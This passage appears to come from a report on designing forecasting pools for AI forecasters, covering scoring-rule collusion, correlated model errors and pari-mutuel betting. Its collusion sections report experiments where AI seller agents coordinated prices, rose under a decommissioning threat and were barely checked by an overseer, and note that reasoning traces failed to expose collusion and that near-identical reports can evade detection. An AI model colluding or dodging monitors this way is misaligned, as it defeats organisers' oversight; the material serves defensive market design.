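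In the paper's example, an event has a 2% chance of happening, and each forecaster has an independent signal that is right 80% of the time. One positive signal raises the probability only to 7.5%, but a third in a row raises it from 25% to 57%. If the market pays $1,000 times the improvement in the Brier score, the first forecaster to report expects to earn 83 cents, the second $2.05, the third $3.11 and the fourth $2.57. A forecaster that would otherwise report first can therefore expect to earn more by waiting.

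In other cases, forecasters rush. If they are all looking for the same fact and only the first to report it gets paid, they may spend more on speed than the information is worth. Schoenebeck and colleagues mention tennis spectators who send live scores so that others can bet a few seconds before the television broadcast catches up.

Their solution, the Marginal Value Prediction Market, pays a forecaster for how much a report improves the combined forecast over time. At each moment, the organiser calculates two combined forecasts, one with the forecaster's report and one without it. After the outcome is known, the forecaster receives the difference between the two forecasts' scores, added up over the time the question is open. The organiser can give more weight to the periods when accuracy matters most.

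Suppose the organiser pays $1 times the score difference each day for ten days, and the starting forecast is 50%. Dana and Eli have independent evidence, and either one's evidence alone would raise the forecast to 70%. Dana reports at the start and Eli after five days, when the combined forecast rises to 84.5%. If the event happens, Dana earns 16 cents a day before Eli's report and 6.6 cents a day after it, or $1.13 in total. If she had waited until day five, she would have earned only 33 cents. She loses more by reporting early if the event doesn't happen, but given her own belief, she expects to earn an average of 4 cents a day over the first five days. Waiting wouldn't increase her earnings after day five, so she has no reason to delay.

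For decisions with a single deadline, Schoenebeck and colleagues propose the Fair Prediction Market, which pays each participant as if they had reported last. If the event happens, Dana and Eli each earn 6.6 cents, regardless of who reported first. In an ordinary market, the first to report would have earned 16 cents and the second 6.6 cents.

Both designs need money from the organiser, and their guarantee of honesty is weaker than that of a sealed weighted-score pool. Honest, prompt reporting is best for each forecaster if the others also report honestly and promptly, but it isn't a dominant strategy. Each forecaster may report only once, so it can't update its forecast. The designs also assume that forecasters' signals are independent given the outcome, which will often be false for AI systems that search the same news. If Dana and Eli had both read the same article, the market would count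 that article twice and publish 84.5%, when the evidence supported a forecast of 70%.

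## Guarding against collusion

Sealed entry hides reports from rivals, but two companies can still compare their forecasts before the deadline, agree on what to submit and settle up afterwards. Under weighted-score wagering and most other proper payment rules, a group whose members disagree can gain this way whatever the outcome.

### How a group gains by agreeing

Suppose an organiser pays three forecasters their Brier scores in dollars. The forecasters believe an event has a 40%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, an average of 60%.

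| Reports | Total payment if the event happens | Total payment if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, 50% and 90% | $2.38 | $1.78 |
| 60%, 60% and 60% | $2.52 | $1.92 |

If all members report the average of their honest forecasts, the group earns 14 cents more whichever outcome occurs. This is coalition arbitrage, a joint misreport that raises a group's total payoff under at least one outcome and lowers it under none. The gain equals the sum of the squared distances between the honest reports and their average, here 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.09.

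According to Freeman, Pennock and colleagues in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* (2020), French showed in 1985 that under every concave score, a group whose members disagree at all gains if they all report their average forecast. A score is concave if the score for an average report is at least as high as the average of the scores for the separate reports, and the Brier score has this property.

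The problem isn't limited to concave scores. Chun and Shachter (2011), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, prove that every smooth, strictly proper score for a yes-or-no event allows coalition arbitrage. The argument has three steps:

1. Let everyone in the group make the same report. As that report rises, the group's total payment rises if the event happens and falls if it doesn't. At some report q between the lowest and highest beliefs, the group's gain over honest reporting is the same under both outcomes.
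2. Consider an onlooker who really believes q. Under a strictly proper score, the onlooker expects a report of q to earn more than any other report, so it expects the group to gain by switching to q.
3. Since the gain doesn't depend on the outcome, it is certain.

The scores differ only in which common report is best. Under the spherical score, two forecasters who believe 10% and 40% gain money between them by both reporting 27.5%, whether or not the event happens. If they both report 25%, they lose money between them when the event happens.

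### Collusion in a weighted-score pool

In a pool that balances, a group can gain only at the expense of outsiders. Suppose the three forecasters in the earlier pool, who staked $1 each, honestly reported 20%, 80% and 50%. Whatever the outcome, one of the first two loses 33 cents and the other wins 27 cents, a joint loss of 6 cents. If those two collude and both report 50%, all three scores are equal and nobody wins or loses money.

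The colluders also need a side payment to make each of them better off. If the event happens, the one at 20% can pay the other 30 cents, and if it doesn't, the same payment can go the other way. Either way, each ends up 3 cents better off than it would have been by reporting honestly.

In general, a coalition that holds stakes of w_C in a pool of W gains

w_C × (1 − w_C/W) × V

where V is the stake-weighted variance of its members' beliefs. The middle factor is the share of the pool that belongs to outsiders. More outsiders therefore make collusion more profitable. With very large outside stakes, the two colluders would gain 18 cents instead of 6.

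A coalition of all the forecasters gains nothing, because there are no outsiders to take money from. The table shows a pool of ten forecasters who each stake $10. Half believe the probability is 30% and half believe it is 70%. Each coalition draws equally from both groups.

| Members | Joint gain | Gain per member |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 cents | 32 cents |
| 4 | 96 cents | 24 cents |
| 6 | 96 cents | 16 cents |
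| 8 | 64 cents | 8 cents |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Chun and Shachter show that, in a large pool with equal stakes, a coalition's joint gain is greatest when it holds half the money. The gain per member is greatest in a small coalition, so colluders have little reason to recruit widely.

A coalition of all participants can still benefit in other ways. Its members could all report 50%, get their stakes back and avoid the work of researching the question. They would also collect any lump-sum subsidy the organiser had added.

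The no-arbitrage mechanism, which stops a single late entrant from making a riskless profit, makes this kind of collusion more rewarding. In the three-person example, if the two colluders report honestly, the mechanism charges them 9 cents in total and gives the outsider nothing, so the organiser keeps the money. The colluders avoid the charge by both reporting 50%. Even a coalition of all the participants gains under this mechanism, because the organiser keeps nothing when all the reports agree.

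Forecasters can belong to a coalition without knowing it. Chun and Shachter describe a web portal that collects forecasts for a pool and pays each user what their forecast would have earned there. The portal instead submits the average of the forecasts and keeps the difference in payouts. It is guaranteed a profit whenever its users disagree, even if it knows nothing about the event.

### Breaking the agreement

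Colluders that submit their own reports have a reason to cheat each other. Suppose the forecaster that believes 80% has promised to report 50% in the three-person pool. It expects to earn 6 cents more by reporting 80% instead, which is twice its share of the joint gain. Honesty is still each forecaster's dominant strategy, so a promise to misreport needs enforcement.

Colluders can enforce their agreement through a portal that submits everyone's reports or a contract between two companies. Otherwise, they have to interact repeatedly and punish anyone who cheats, for example by refusing to cooperate on later questions. To do this, they need to know what their partners submitted, which they can see after every round in a public commit-and-reveal system.

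### What the organiser loses

With the Brier score, colluders who want a guaranteed gain all report the stake-weighted average of their forecasts, which leaves the pool's overall average unchanged. Chun and Shachter point out that an organiser who uses only this average therefore loses nothing. But the collusion hides the colluders' separate forecasts, and obtaining separate forecasts was the main reason for running a pool instead of a market.

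In the first example, the organiser sees three forecasts of 60% and may mistake the agreement for confidence. It can't tell that one forecaster believed the probability was 90%, perhaps because that forecaster had found something the others missed. If the event happens, all three get the same score, so the organiser learns nothing about which of them to trust next time.

The average forecast is safe only if the colluders want a guaranteed gain. Someone who controls a coalition's reports and wants the highest expected payoff should submit their own forecast for every member. A portal run by an overconfident person could therefore replace fifty independent forecasts with copies of a single bad forecast.

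### Payment rules that resist collusion

Chun and Shachter doubted that any strictly proper payment rule could prevent coalition arbitrage. Freeman and colleagues came close in 2020 with a rule that works if nobody reports a probability too near 0 or 1. With n forecasters, it pays forecaster i

D^k + k × (x − pᵢ) × D^(k−1)

where D is the sum of all the reports minus n/2, x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, and k is an even number that the organiser chooses. Given the others' reports, this is a strictly proper score, so an individual should be honest.

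A coalition's total payment depends on its own reports only through their sum, so moving the reports towards their average without changing the sum doesn't change the payment. If k is large enough, lowering the sum reduces the coalition's payment when the event happens, and raising the sum reduces it when the event doesn't happen.

The drawback is that k must be large. If all reports lie between ε and 1 − ε, the proof requires k to be greater than (n + 2)/(2ε). For five forecasters limited to reports between 10% and 90%, k must be at least 36. Freeman and colleagues put the largest payments at around 10¹³ dollars. Even within the permitted range, if all five forecasters reported 90% and the event didn't happen, each would owe about a trillion dollars. Dividing every payment by a huge number would make the rule affordable, but forecasters whose reports averaged about 50% would then earn almost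 the same whatever they reported.

Freeman and colleagues therefore also consider rules with weaker incentives. One design pays each forecaster a fixed prize for putting more than 50% on the outcome that occurs, plus the score of the median report. Since everyone receives the same score, a group can't gain by averaging its members' reports. Moving the median raises that score under one outcome only by lowering it under the other.

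When the organiser pays everyone the median score, a forecaster's exact probability matters only if it can affect the median, so many small lies lose the forecaster no money. But every lie would lose money against some combination of rival reports, as in the double clinching auction. Freeman and colleagues consider this a practical option for an organiser worried about collusion, but the organiser has to fund it, and it does little to reward the best forecaster.

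### Neyman and Roughgarden's rule

Neyman and Roughgarden proved in 2022 that a strictly proper rule can rule out coalition arbitrage for all reports, including 0 and 1. Edwards (2024), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, gives their formula. With m forecasters, forecaster i receives

s(pᵢ, x) − (m − 1)² × s(rᵢ, x) + α × (the probability that rᵢ gives to the actual outcome)

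where s is the Brier score, rᵢ is the average of the other forecasters' reports and α is a constant. A negative α works, and so does a large enough positive one. With the Brier score as defined here, 2(m − 1)² is large enough.

A forecaster's own report appears only in the first term, so a forecaster acting alone does best by reporting honestly. The other terms deal with groups by lowering each forecaster's payout as the other forecasters, including its coalition partners, become more accurate.

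The factor (m − 1)² scales the charge so that its squared term in pᵢ cancels the one in the forecaster's own score. This works because multiplying the average of the other m − 1 reports by m − 1 gives their sum, which is the sum of all the reports minus pᵢ. The remaining terms are linear in pᵢ, so the coalition's total payment depends only on the sum of its reports. The group at 40%, 50% and 90% therefore gains nothing by moving to 60%.

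The group could still try to change the sum. With a negative α, a higher sum always lowers the group's payment if the event happens and raises it if it doesn't. With a large positive α, the effects are reversed. In both cases, the group can't gain under one outcome without losing under the other.

The payments are far smaller than under the 2020 rule but still awkwardly large. With ten forecasters, (m − 1)² is 81. Suppose α is −$1 and all ten honestly report 70%. If the event happens, each forecaster earns 91 cents for its own score and pays $73.71 for its rivals' accuracy. If it doesn't happen, the two amounts are 51 cents and $41.31.

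To ensure that nobody could owe money, the organiser would have to add $82 to each payment. It would then pay the ten forecasters $85 in total if the event happened and $409 if it didn't, or $182 on average. Paying ordinary Brier scores would cost $7.90. Each forecaster's payment would differ by $32.40 between the two outcomes, while a ten-point lie would cost it only a cent on average, so a cautious forecaster might well exaggerate to insure itself against the worse outcome.

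### The open question of expected gains

Colluders who can't guarantee a gain may still be able to raise their expected payoff. Suppose two colluders both believe 80%, an outsider reports 50%, and the organiser uses Neyman and Roughgarden's rule with α at −$1. If both colluders report 0%, they gain $2.40 between them if the event happens and lose $2.40 if it doesn't. By their own beliefs, this raises their expected payoff by $1.44, and the organiser receives two forecasts of 0% instead of 80%.

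A positive α of $8 would be less damaging, because the same pair would then do best by both reporting 100%, which errs in the right direction.

Neyman and Roughgarden asked whether any strictly proper rule could prevent expected gains as well. Edwards claims to answer this with two randomised designs. In "scoring pairs", the organiser matches the forecasters at random after they report, and each receives its own score minus its opponent's. In "scoring rings", the organiser arranges them in a random circle, and each receives its own score minus that of the forecaster behind it. Rings balance for any number of forecasters, while pairs require an even number. The idea is that colluders can't coordinate their reports if they don't know in advance who will face whom.

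The proofs appear not to have been checked in print, but a small example contradicts them. Suppose four forecasters enter scoring pairs, and two of them, whose honest forecasts are 20% and 80%, collude. One time in three the colluders are paired with each other, and their joint payoff is zero whatever they report. Otherwise each is paired with an outsider, and their joint payoff is the sum of their own scores minus the outsiders' scores. If both colluders report 50%, their scores total 1.50 instead of 1.32, whatever the outcome. They therefore gain 18 cents two times out of three and never do worse than by reporting honestly. In scoring rings, the same agreement raises their average joint payoff by 12 cents under either outcome, although some arrangements of the circle leave them worse off.

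Edwards treats the two colluders as opponents and overlooks the times when they face outsiders. Edwards also considers only whether each forecaster would do better to tell the truth while its partner kept lying, and doesn't compare colluding with both being honest. Even without side payments, the colluders whose honest forecasts are 20% and 80% can agree to report 0% and 100%. Each then thinks the other is making the bigger mistake and expects to earn about 5 cents more than if both had been honest.

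Neyman and Roughgarden's question therefore remains open. For a pool without outside funding, none of these proposals offers a workable defence against collusion.

### Similar forecasts without collusion

Whether collusion matters in practice depends on how AI forecasters behave. Reports from different systems may move together because the systems learned the same habits in training, because they adapted to each other's past behaviour (tacit coordination), or because somebody made an agreement.

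The evidence is strongest for shared habits. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) gave ten copies of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model $100 each to bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The copies were not told to cooperate, but the correlation between their errors was 0.70. Ten such copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters by the usual formula, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of forecasters and ρ the correlation. The market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy working alone, and a market of forty copies did no better.

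Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference optimisation, the stage of training that teaches a model to produce answers people prefer. In one family of models with eight billion parameters, the correlation was 0.56 before this stage and 0.80 after it.

Different suppliers' models also make similar mistakes. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between four model families. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. At 0.77, three models provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Some correlation is unavoidable, since an unlikely event surprises every good forecaster. But correlation may increase as models improve, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate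 models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

This similarity harms the organiser in much the same way as collusion, since several reports contain little more information than one. It also reduces the gain from colluding. In a pool of ten with $10 stakes, two forecasters that differ by 10 points can gain only 4 cents by reporting their average, compared with $1.44 if they differ by 60 points.

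### Tacit coordination among AI sellers

In most experiments on collusion between AI agents, the agents act as sellers who set prices. They choose their prices at the same time, see the results and repeat this for many rounds. The sellers earn more if they all keep prices high, but each can gain by undercutting the others.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran such a market with agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an open model that reasons before it answers. They told "patient" agents to maximise long-term profit and "myopic" agents to focus on the short term.

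| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one myopic | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| A large and a small model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Coordination was fragile. It weakened when one agent couldn't see its rival's past prices, and it almost disappeared with five sellers. Using models of different sizes did not weaken it, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

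An organiser might hope that using several suppliers would prevent coordination. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this with inexpensive models from four companies in markets of four sellers. Each of eleven combinations played 20 games of 200 rounds, with no messages between sellers. On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% the monopoly profit, all-Claude markets reached 79%, all-Gemini markets 72% and all-DeepSeek markets 24%. GPT sellers earned less than the competitive profit, but only because most of their prices drifted so high that customers left.

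Mixed markets averaged 31% and single-model markets 40%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Markets combining Claude and Gemini reached 92%, while those with one seller from each company reached only 2%. After Lee corrects for testing seven mixtures, no single mixture has a statistically significant effect either. Mixing models may help, but these results don't show that it does so reliably.

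High prices also don't prove that the sellers are coordinating. In Lee's experiment, every Gemini seller in every game opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, before seeing anything the other sellers did. An investigator who saw only those prices might suspect an agreement.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) introduces a better test, which copies a running market, forces one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compares the rival's next move in the two versions. If both sellers charge 1.81 and one has to drop to 1.63, a rival enforcing a cartel should respond with a price cut that makes the first one unprofitable. A rival that keeps charging 1.81 is probably following a fixed habit.

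Only one of the nine prompted pricing agents punished the price cut. Training sometimes produced punishment. Small models trained against copies of themselves learned to ignore their rivals, but models trained against a seller that undercut them learned to match its cuts, and in four of nine training runs this sustained high prices.

### Agreement between AI agents

Agents that can talk to each other coordinate more. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five AI sellers and five AI buyers traded metal for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. Some groups of sellers could send each other a message every round, though nobody told them to use the messages to fix prices.

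Sellers with messages asked for higher prices, and their asking prices grew closer together. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without. The sellers' total profit was lower with messages, at $451 compared with $613, because higher asking prices can mean fewer sales. There were only ten sessions of each kind, and the uncertainty ranges overlap for both trade price and profit, so the change in the sellers' behaviour is clearer than any benefit to them.

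Agrawal and colleagues also told some sellers that an overseer was reading their messages and could revoke their licence. The average price fell to $86.24. In other sessions, the chief executive sent a message threatening to decommission sellers that didn't maintain healthy profit margins, and the average price rose to $96.26. With both the threat and the overseer, the average price was $96.16, so monitoring made almost no difference once the agents were under pressure to make money.

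It is hard to say how far these results apply to forecasting. Most of the evidence comes from simulated markets, as *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) notes, and coordinating without communication is harder in a weighted-score pool than in a market where sellers set prices. A seller can see at once that a high price is profitable when its rival also charges one. Two forecasters who move their forecasts towards each other gain a few cents, too little to distinguish from luck on any single question, and neither knows how far to move without knowing the other's belief.

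Tacit coordination therefore seems unlikely in a sealed pool, although forecasters that meet thousands of times and see each other's past reports might learn it. An explicit agreement is easier. The operators of two systems can arrange one, and agents with a shared message channel and strong orders to maximise profit might do so without being asked. Shared habits need no arrangement, and an organiser should expect them in any pool of language models.

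### Practical measures

The organiser can start by cutting off communication between agents. If it runs the agents itself, it can give them separate memory and no way to message each other. If outside companies run them, it can control only what the pool reveals. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, note that sealed bids weaken cartels because a member can cheat without being caught immediately, and that regulators sometimes restrict detailed price data for the same reason. A forecasting pool could publish only its average and tell each forecaster only its own payout. But in a small pool, colluders might work out a partner's report from the average. Participants would also have to trust the organiser's calculations, and commit-and-reveal was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

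Dividing the forecasters at random among several pools doesn't help. Suppose two colluders whose honest forecasts are 20% and 80% each stake $10 in the same pool of ten equal stakes. Together they gain $1.44 by both reporting 50%. In two separate pools of that size on the same question, they gain $1.62, because each bets against nine outsiders instead of eight. An organiser that suspects two forecasters should put them in a pool by themselves, where they can win money only from each other.

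Using varied suppliers makes forecasts more informative but increases the disagreement that colluders exploit, though the benefit to the forecast probably matters more. In Begin and colleagues' experiment, ten forecasters were initially as informative as about 1.4 independent ones. Mixing two model families raised that figure to 2.3, while giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, raised it to about 2.

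Statistical tests can flag suspicious reports, for instance when two systems that used to differ by 15 points begin to match exactly. Colluders can evade such a test by reporting slightly different numbers. If the pair at 20% and 80% report 48% and 52% instead of 50% each, they lose less than half a percent of their gain. Tests are also likely to flag honest systems, since two that run the same model may match for years.

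An experiment can separate these cases better than past data can. The organiser could give useful private evidence to only one of the two forecasters, much as Tran and Yu change one seller's price and watch its rival. If the second forecaster's sealed report moves in the same direction as the first's, across enough questions to rule out coincidence, information is probably passing between them. Shared training can't explain the movement, because the second system never received the evidence. The organiser has to choose evidence that the second system couldn't find through its own searches.

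Reading the agents' reasoning is a less reliable way to detect collusion. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes an experiment in which the model whose stated reasoning most closely matched its actions still kept prices above the competitive level. The survey concludes that an agent's written reasoning isn't enough to detect collusion.

Penalties work best when the organiser has proof of collusion. To get it, the organiser could confiscate colluders' stakes but let the first to confess keep its own, much as competition authorities offer leniency to the first cartel member to come forward. Any reward for confessing should be smaller than the partner's confiscated stake, or an operator could enter two accounts and have one inform on the other for a profit. A ban has to apply to the operator and not just the system because, as Idowu and colleagues point out, a developer can copy or slightly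 modify an AI agent at almost no cost and enter it as a new one.

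## Using a pari-mutuel pool instead

Joseph Oller invented the pari-mutuel pool in 1867, and racetracks still take billions of dollars in bets through it every year. It seems poorly suited to collecting honest probabilities because participants back an outcome instead of reporting a probability, their best bet depends on what everyone else does, and the best informed tend to wait until the pool is about to close. But it has practical advantages over weighted-score pools, and its long record shows how people and programs behave when betting real money.

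### Why organisers still choose it

Participants only pick an outcome and an amount, so they have very little to learn. They also don't need anyone to take the other side. Pennock (2004), in *A Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Market for Hedging, Wagering, and Information Aggregation*, points out that a buyer in an ordinary market has to find a seller, and that a bookmaker who removes this problem may lose a lot of money. A pari-mutuel organiser can't lose money, because it only moves money from losers to winners. It can also charge a fee, and American racetracks typically keep about 20% of the money bet. Freeman and Pennock observe that nearly all betting systems in real use charge their participants instead of subsidising them.

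The pool also puts every dollar at risk. In the original pari-mutuel example, Ann and Bob bet $10 and $20 on the event and Cara bets $30 against it, so one side loses its whole $30. When the same three people report probabilities in a weighted-score pool, no more than $5.55 changes hands.

The odds can also serve as a forecast. If a fraction f of the money is on the event, each winning dollar returns 1/f dollars, so a bet on the event breaks even on average when its probability is f. Ann, Bob and Cara's pool therefore implies a probability of 50%. *The Timing of Parimutuel Bets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) reports that in racing data going back to 1949, a horse's share of the money closely tracks its chance of winning. The main exception is the favourite–longshot bias, in which favourites win more often than their share of the money implies and outsiders less often.

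A fee makes the pool's forecast less precise. With a 20% fee and equal money on both sides, a winning dollar returns $1.60, so a forecaster expects to profit from backing the event only if it believes the event is more than 62.5% likely, and from backing the other side only if it believes the event is less than 37.5% likely. A forecaster whose estimate falls in between should not bet, so the organiser learns nothing from it.

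### Which side to back

Suppose others have staked W₁ on the event and W₀ against it, and a forecaster with belief q is about to stake w. Its expected return from backing the event is

q × w × (W₁ + W₀ + w)/(W₁ + w)

and from betting against it

(1 − q) × w × (W₁ + W₀ + w)/(W₀ + w)

The stake and the size of the whole pool appear in both expressions, so they cancel. This leaves the earlier condition that backing the event is the better bet if q/(1 − q) is greater than (W₁ + w)/(W₀ + w). A percentage fee reduces both returns by the same proportion, so it affects whether to bet but not which side to choose.

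The table applies the condition to a $10 bet.

| Others' stakes, for and against | Back the event above a belief of | Best bet at 60% | Best bet at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 and $90 | 23% | For | For |
| $30 and $30 | 50% | For | For |
| $90 and $20 | 77% | Against | For |
| $290 and $10 | 94% | Against | Against |

A forecaster who gives the event a 60% chance and one who gives it 90% make the same bet in three of the four pools, so the organiser often can't tell from a bet which belief a forecaster holds. Even the forecaster at 90% should sometimes bet against the event, because for any belief short of certainty, either side can be the better bet, depending on rivals' stakes. The pool therefore generally has no dominant strategy, as Lambert and colleagues note.

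The size of a bet can reveal more. A forecaster that bets last, with no fee and no limit on its money, maximises its expected profit by staking

√(W₁ × W₀ × q/(1 − q)) − W₁

on the event, provided this is positive. With $30 already on each side, that is $6.74 at a belief of 60%, $15.83 at 70% and $60 at 90%. But a forecaster with only $10 to spend stakes $10 at both 70% and 90%, so the organiser would need to know its budget to infer its belief.

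Even without a budget limit, the forecaster stops betting before the odds match its belief. After the $60 bet, 75% of the money is on the event, although the forecaster believes it is 90% likely. It stops there because each extra dollar would lower the return on the dollars it has already staked. This is one explanation of the favourite–longshot bias, because well-informed bettors with a lot of money don't push a favourite's share of the pool as high as its chance of winning.

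### Letting a proxy place the bet

Participants would not need to guess the final odds if they could keep switching sides until nobody wanted to move. In 1959, Eisenberg and Gale proved that if each bettor has fixed beliefs and a fixed budget, there is exactly one set of odds at which no bettor wants to change their bets. *Racetrack Betting and Consensus of Subjective Probabilities* later showed that a model of betting over time converges to the same equilibrium.

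The pari-mutuel consensus mechanism goes straight to that equilibrium. Each participant reports a probability and a stake, and a software proxy moves the stake to whichever outcome has the higher expected return. As in the double clinching auction, each bet is a purchase of "yes" or "no" contracts, which pay $1 if they are right. The mechanism finds a price π such that

- everyone who reports more than π spends their stake on yes contracts at π each,
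- everyone who reports less than π spends it on no contracts at 1 − π each, and
- the numbers of yes and no contracts are equal.

Ann, Bob and Cara report 80%, 60% and 30%. At a price of 50 cents, Ann's $10 buys 20 yes contracts, Bob's $20 buys 40, and Cara's $30 buys 60 no contracts, so the pool balances.

Sometimes the price equals one forecaster's report. Freeman and Pennock give an example with reports of 30%, 50%, 60% and 80%, and stakes of $1, $1, $3 and $6. The forecaster at 80% buys 10 yes contracts at 60 cents each. The first two can afford only 5 no contracts between them at 40 cents each. The forecaster at 60% buys the other 5 with $2 of its $3. Its expected profit is zero because the price equals its own belief.

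The mechanism collects a probability from everyone, but this may not solve the problem of coarse bets, because much of what participants report may not affect the price. If Bob raises his report from 60% to 95%, he still buys yes contracts with the same $20, and the price stays at 50%, although the stake-weighted average of the reports rises from 48% to 60%. *Racetrack Betting and Consensus of Subjective Probabilities* also finds that, in several plausible settings, the equilibrium itself produces the usual bias, with less money on favourites and more on longshots than the bettors' average belief would justify.

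### What the proxy gets right, and how lying can pay

Freeman and Pennock show that the consensus mechanism has six desirable properties. The first five were covered above: payoffs don't depend on who the participants are, gains and losses balance, honest forecasters never expect to lose, forecasters gain nothing by splitting a stake, and no mutually attractive side bet remains (Pareto optimality). The sixth is envy-freeness, meaning no forecaster would rather have another's bet if it could afford it.

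No other mechanism has all six properties, provided the stakes aren't too heavily concentrated on the most extreme reports. The proof first shows that everyone on the same side must pay the same price. If two people paid different prices for yes contracts, they could split their stakes into equal pieces, and the holder of a piece bought at the higher price would envy the holder of one bought at the lower price. Balance then requires the yes and no prices to add up to $1, and Pareto optimality requires everyone to spend their whole stake, except possibly those whose report equals the price.

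The consensus mechanism is Pareto optimal, but it can't also be incentive compatible, because the impossibility theorem behind the double clinching auction rules out that combination. The auction gives up Pareto optimality to keep incentive compatibility.

Suppose three forecasters stake $1 each and believe an event's probability is 40%, 66.7% and 80%, respectively. If all report honestly, $2 of the $3 is bet on the event, so a contract costs 66.7 cents. The middle forecaster expects no profit because it pays what it thinks the contract is worth. If it reports 60% instead, its proxy spends 50 cents, the price settles at 60 cents, and it expects to make 5.6 cents. Like a large buyer, it profits by holding back to keep the price down.

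A forecaster needs precise information to profit from such a lie. Freeman and Pennock prove that a profitable misreport must exactly equal the price it creates. A forecaster that guesses this price wrong may buy the wrong kind of contract, at a price that is good only according to its false report.

To see how often lying could pay, they simulated pools using forecasts of 1,643 American football games from an online contest. Each game had between 64 and 1,574 participants. The participants hadn't staked money, so the researchers generated the stakes. For each game, they took 50 participants and tried every whole-percentage report.

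When a few participants held most of the money, lying was profitable in only 55 of the 82,150 cases (0.07%). Those participants had stakes averaging 119 times the normal size. Their best lie differed from their belief by about 4 percentage points and earned them 1% to 2% of their stake. With equal stakes, the researchers found no profitable lies.

In pools of ten, around 10% of participants could gain by lying, compared with fewer than 2% in pools of fifty. An organiser with half a dozen AI forecasters should therefore expect more opportunities to gain by lying than the headline figure suggests. However, the simulated liars knew everyone else's report, which sealed entry would prevent.

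The simulations count only lies that make money, but many others neither make nor lose money. For example, Bob gets the same contracts whether he reports 51% or 100%. If he is unsure where the price will settle, an honest report is the safest way to end up on the right side of it, but the mechanism gives him little reason to work out whether he believes 60% or 70%. The organiser should therefore treat the individual reports with more caution than those from a weighted-score pool.

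### Why informed bettors wait

Pennock gives two reasons to delay a pari-mutuel bet: news may arrive, and the final odds become clearer. A proxy handles changing odds by moving the stake. It can't respond to news unless it also learns that news, and it doesn't stop rivals from learning from an early bet.

Suppose a pool holds $30 on each side, and a forecaster with good private evidence puts the event at 70%. If it bets $10 on the event just before the close, it expects to get back $12.25. If it bets early, two rivals may infer that it knows something and add $10 each on the same side, which would lower its expected return to $10.50. In a market where each buyer locks in a price at purchase, the first buyer would keep the original price and the followers would pay more. In a pari-mutuel pool, all bets on the same outcome earn the same return per dollar, so the followers reduce the leader's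 profit.

Ottaviani and Sørensen model this as a race between two horses. Recreational bettors place known amounts at the start. Many privately informed bettors, each too small to move the odds alone, then choose when to bet and on which horse, while a public board shows the running totals. In equilibrium they all wait until the last period, and if any bets do come earlier, those bets reveal nothing.

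The simultaneous rush at the end distorts the forecast. In one version of the model, the track takes 15%, and recreational bettors stake as much on each horse as all the informed bettors have in total. An informed bettor backs horse A if it puts A's chance of winning above 68.5%, backs horse B if it puts A's chance below 31.5%, and otherwise doesn't bet. A attracts 58% of the money when A is going to win and 42% when B is. The model has so many informed bettors that these totals reveal the winner with certainty, but someone who reads the odds as probabilities would give the winner only a 58% chance.

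This bias persists because each bettor knows only its own evidence when it bets, and the totals that would have made it more confident appear after the pool has closed. *Surprised by the Parimutuel Odds?* makes this argument and finds that the bias would vanish if bettors could revise their bets until nobody wanted to change. A pool has to close at some point, but an organiser with results from enough past questions could learn how to convert the final odds into better probabilities.

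The incentive reverses when a few large bettors share the same information. They have nothing to hide from one another, and each wants to bet before the others worsen the odds. Suppose there is no fee, recreational bettors have put $30 on each side, and two large forecasters both believe the event is 90% likely. If they bet at the same time, each stakes about $65 and expects to make $4.46. If one bets first, it stakes about $80 and expects to make $4.53, while the other then stakes about $62 and expects to make $3.53. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that, in games like this, either all the large bettors or all but one bet in the first period.

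A pool of AI systems could show both patterns. Several companies running similar models on the same news might race to bet first, while a company with its own data waits. If so, the early odds would mostly reflect what everyone already knew.

A random closing time weakens the incentive to wait. In the model, informed bettors hold back only while they are certain the pool will stay open. Once it might close, some of them bet and reveal part of what they know. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because in laboratory pools with random closing times, some participants risked waiting and still had money left to bet when the pool closed. The organiser also has to draw the closing time in a way that participants can trust but can't predict.

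### What late money reveals in Japan

In *Are Final Market Prices Sufficient for Information Aggregation?*, Hanyu, Ishii and colleagues (2025) tested the theory on races run by the Japan Racing Association between 2004 and 2023. The association takes more than 2.8 trillion yen (about $19 billion) in bets a year and keeps 20% of the win pool. Its records include the odds roughly every five minutes until betting closes, one minute before the scheduled start.

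People tend to bet late in pari-mutuel pools. In a typical race, only about a quarter of the money is in the pool 20 minutes before the start, and nearly half arrives in the last five minutes.

Hanyu and colleagues then asked whether a horse's final odds contain everything the betting reveals about its chances. If they did, two horses with the same final odds would earn the same average return, however the odds had reached that level. The researchers compared 894,127 race entries, allowing for factors such as the track, the jockey and the horse's age. Among horses with similar final odds, those whose odds had fallen by 10% in the last five minutes returned about 3.4 yen more per 100 yen bet than those whose odds hadn't moved. At the median odds, this is about 14 times the difference in return associated with a 10% difference in the final odds.

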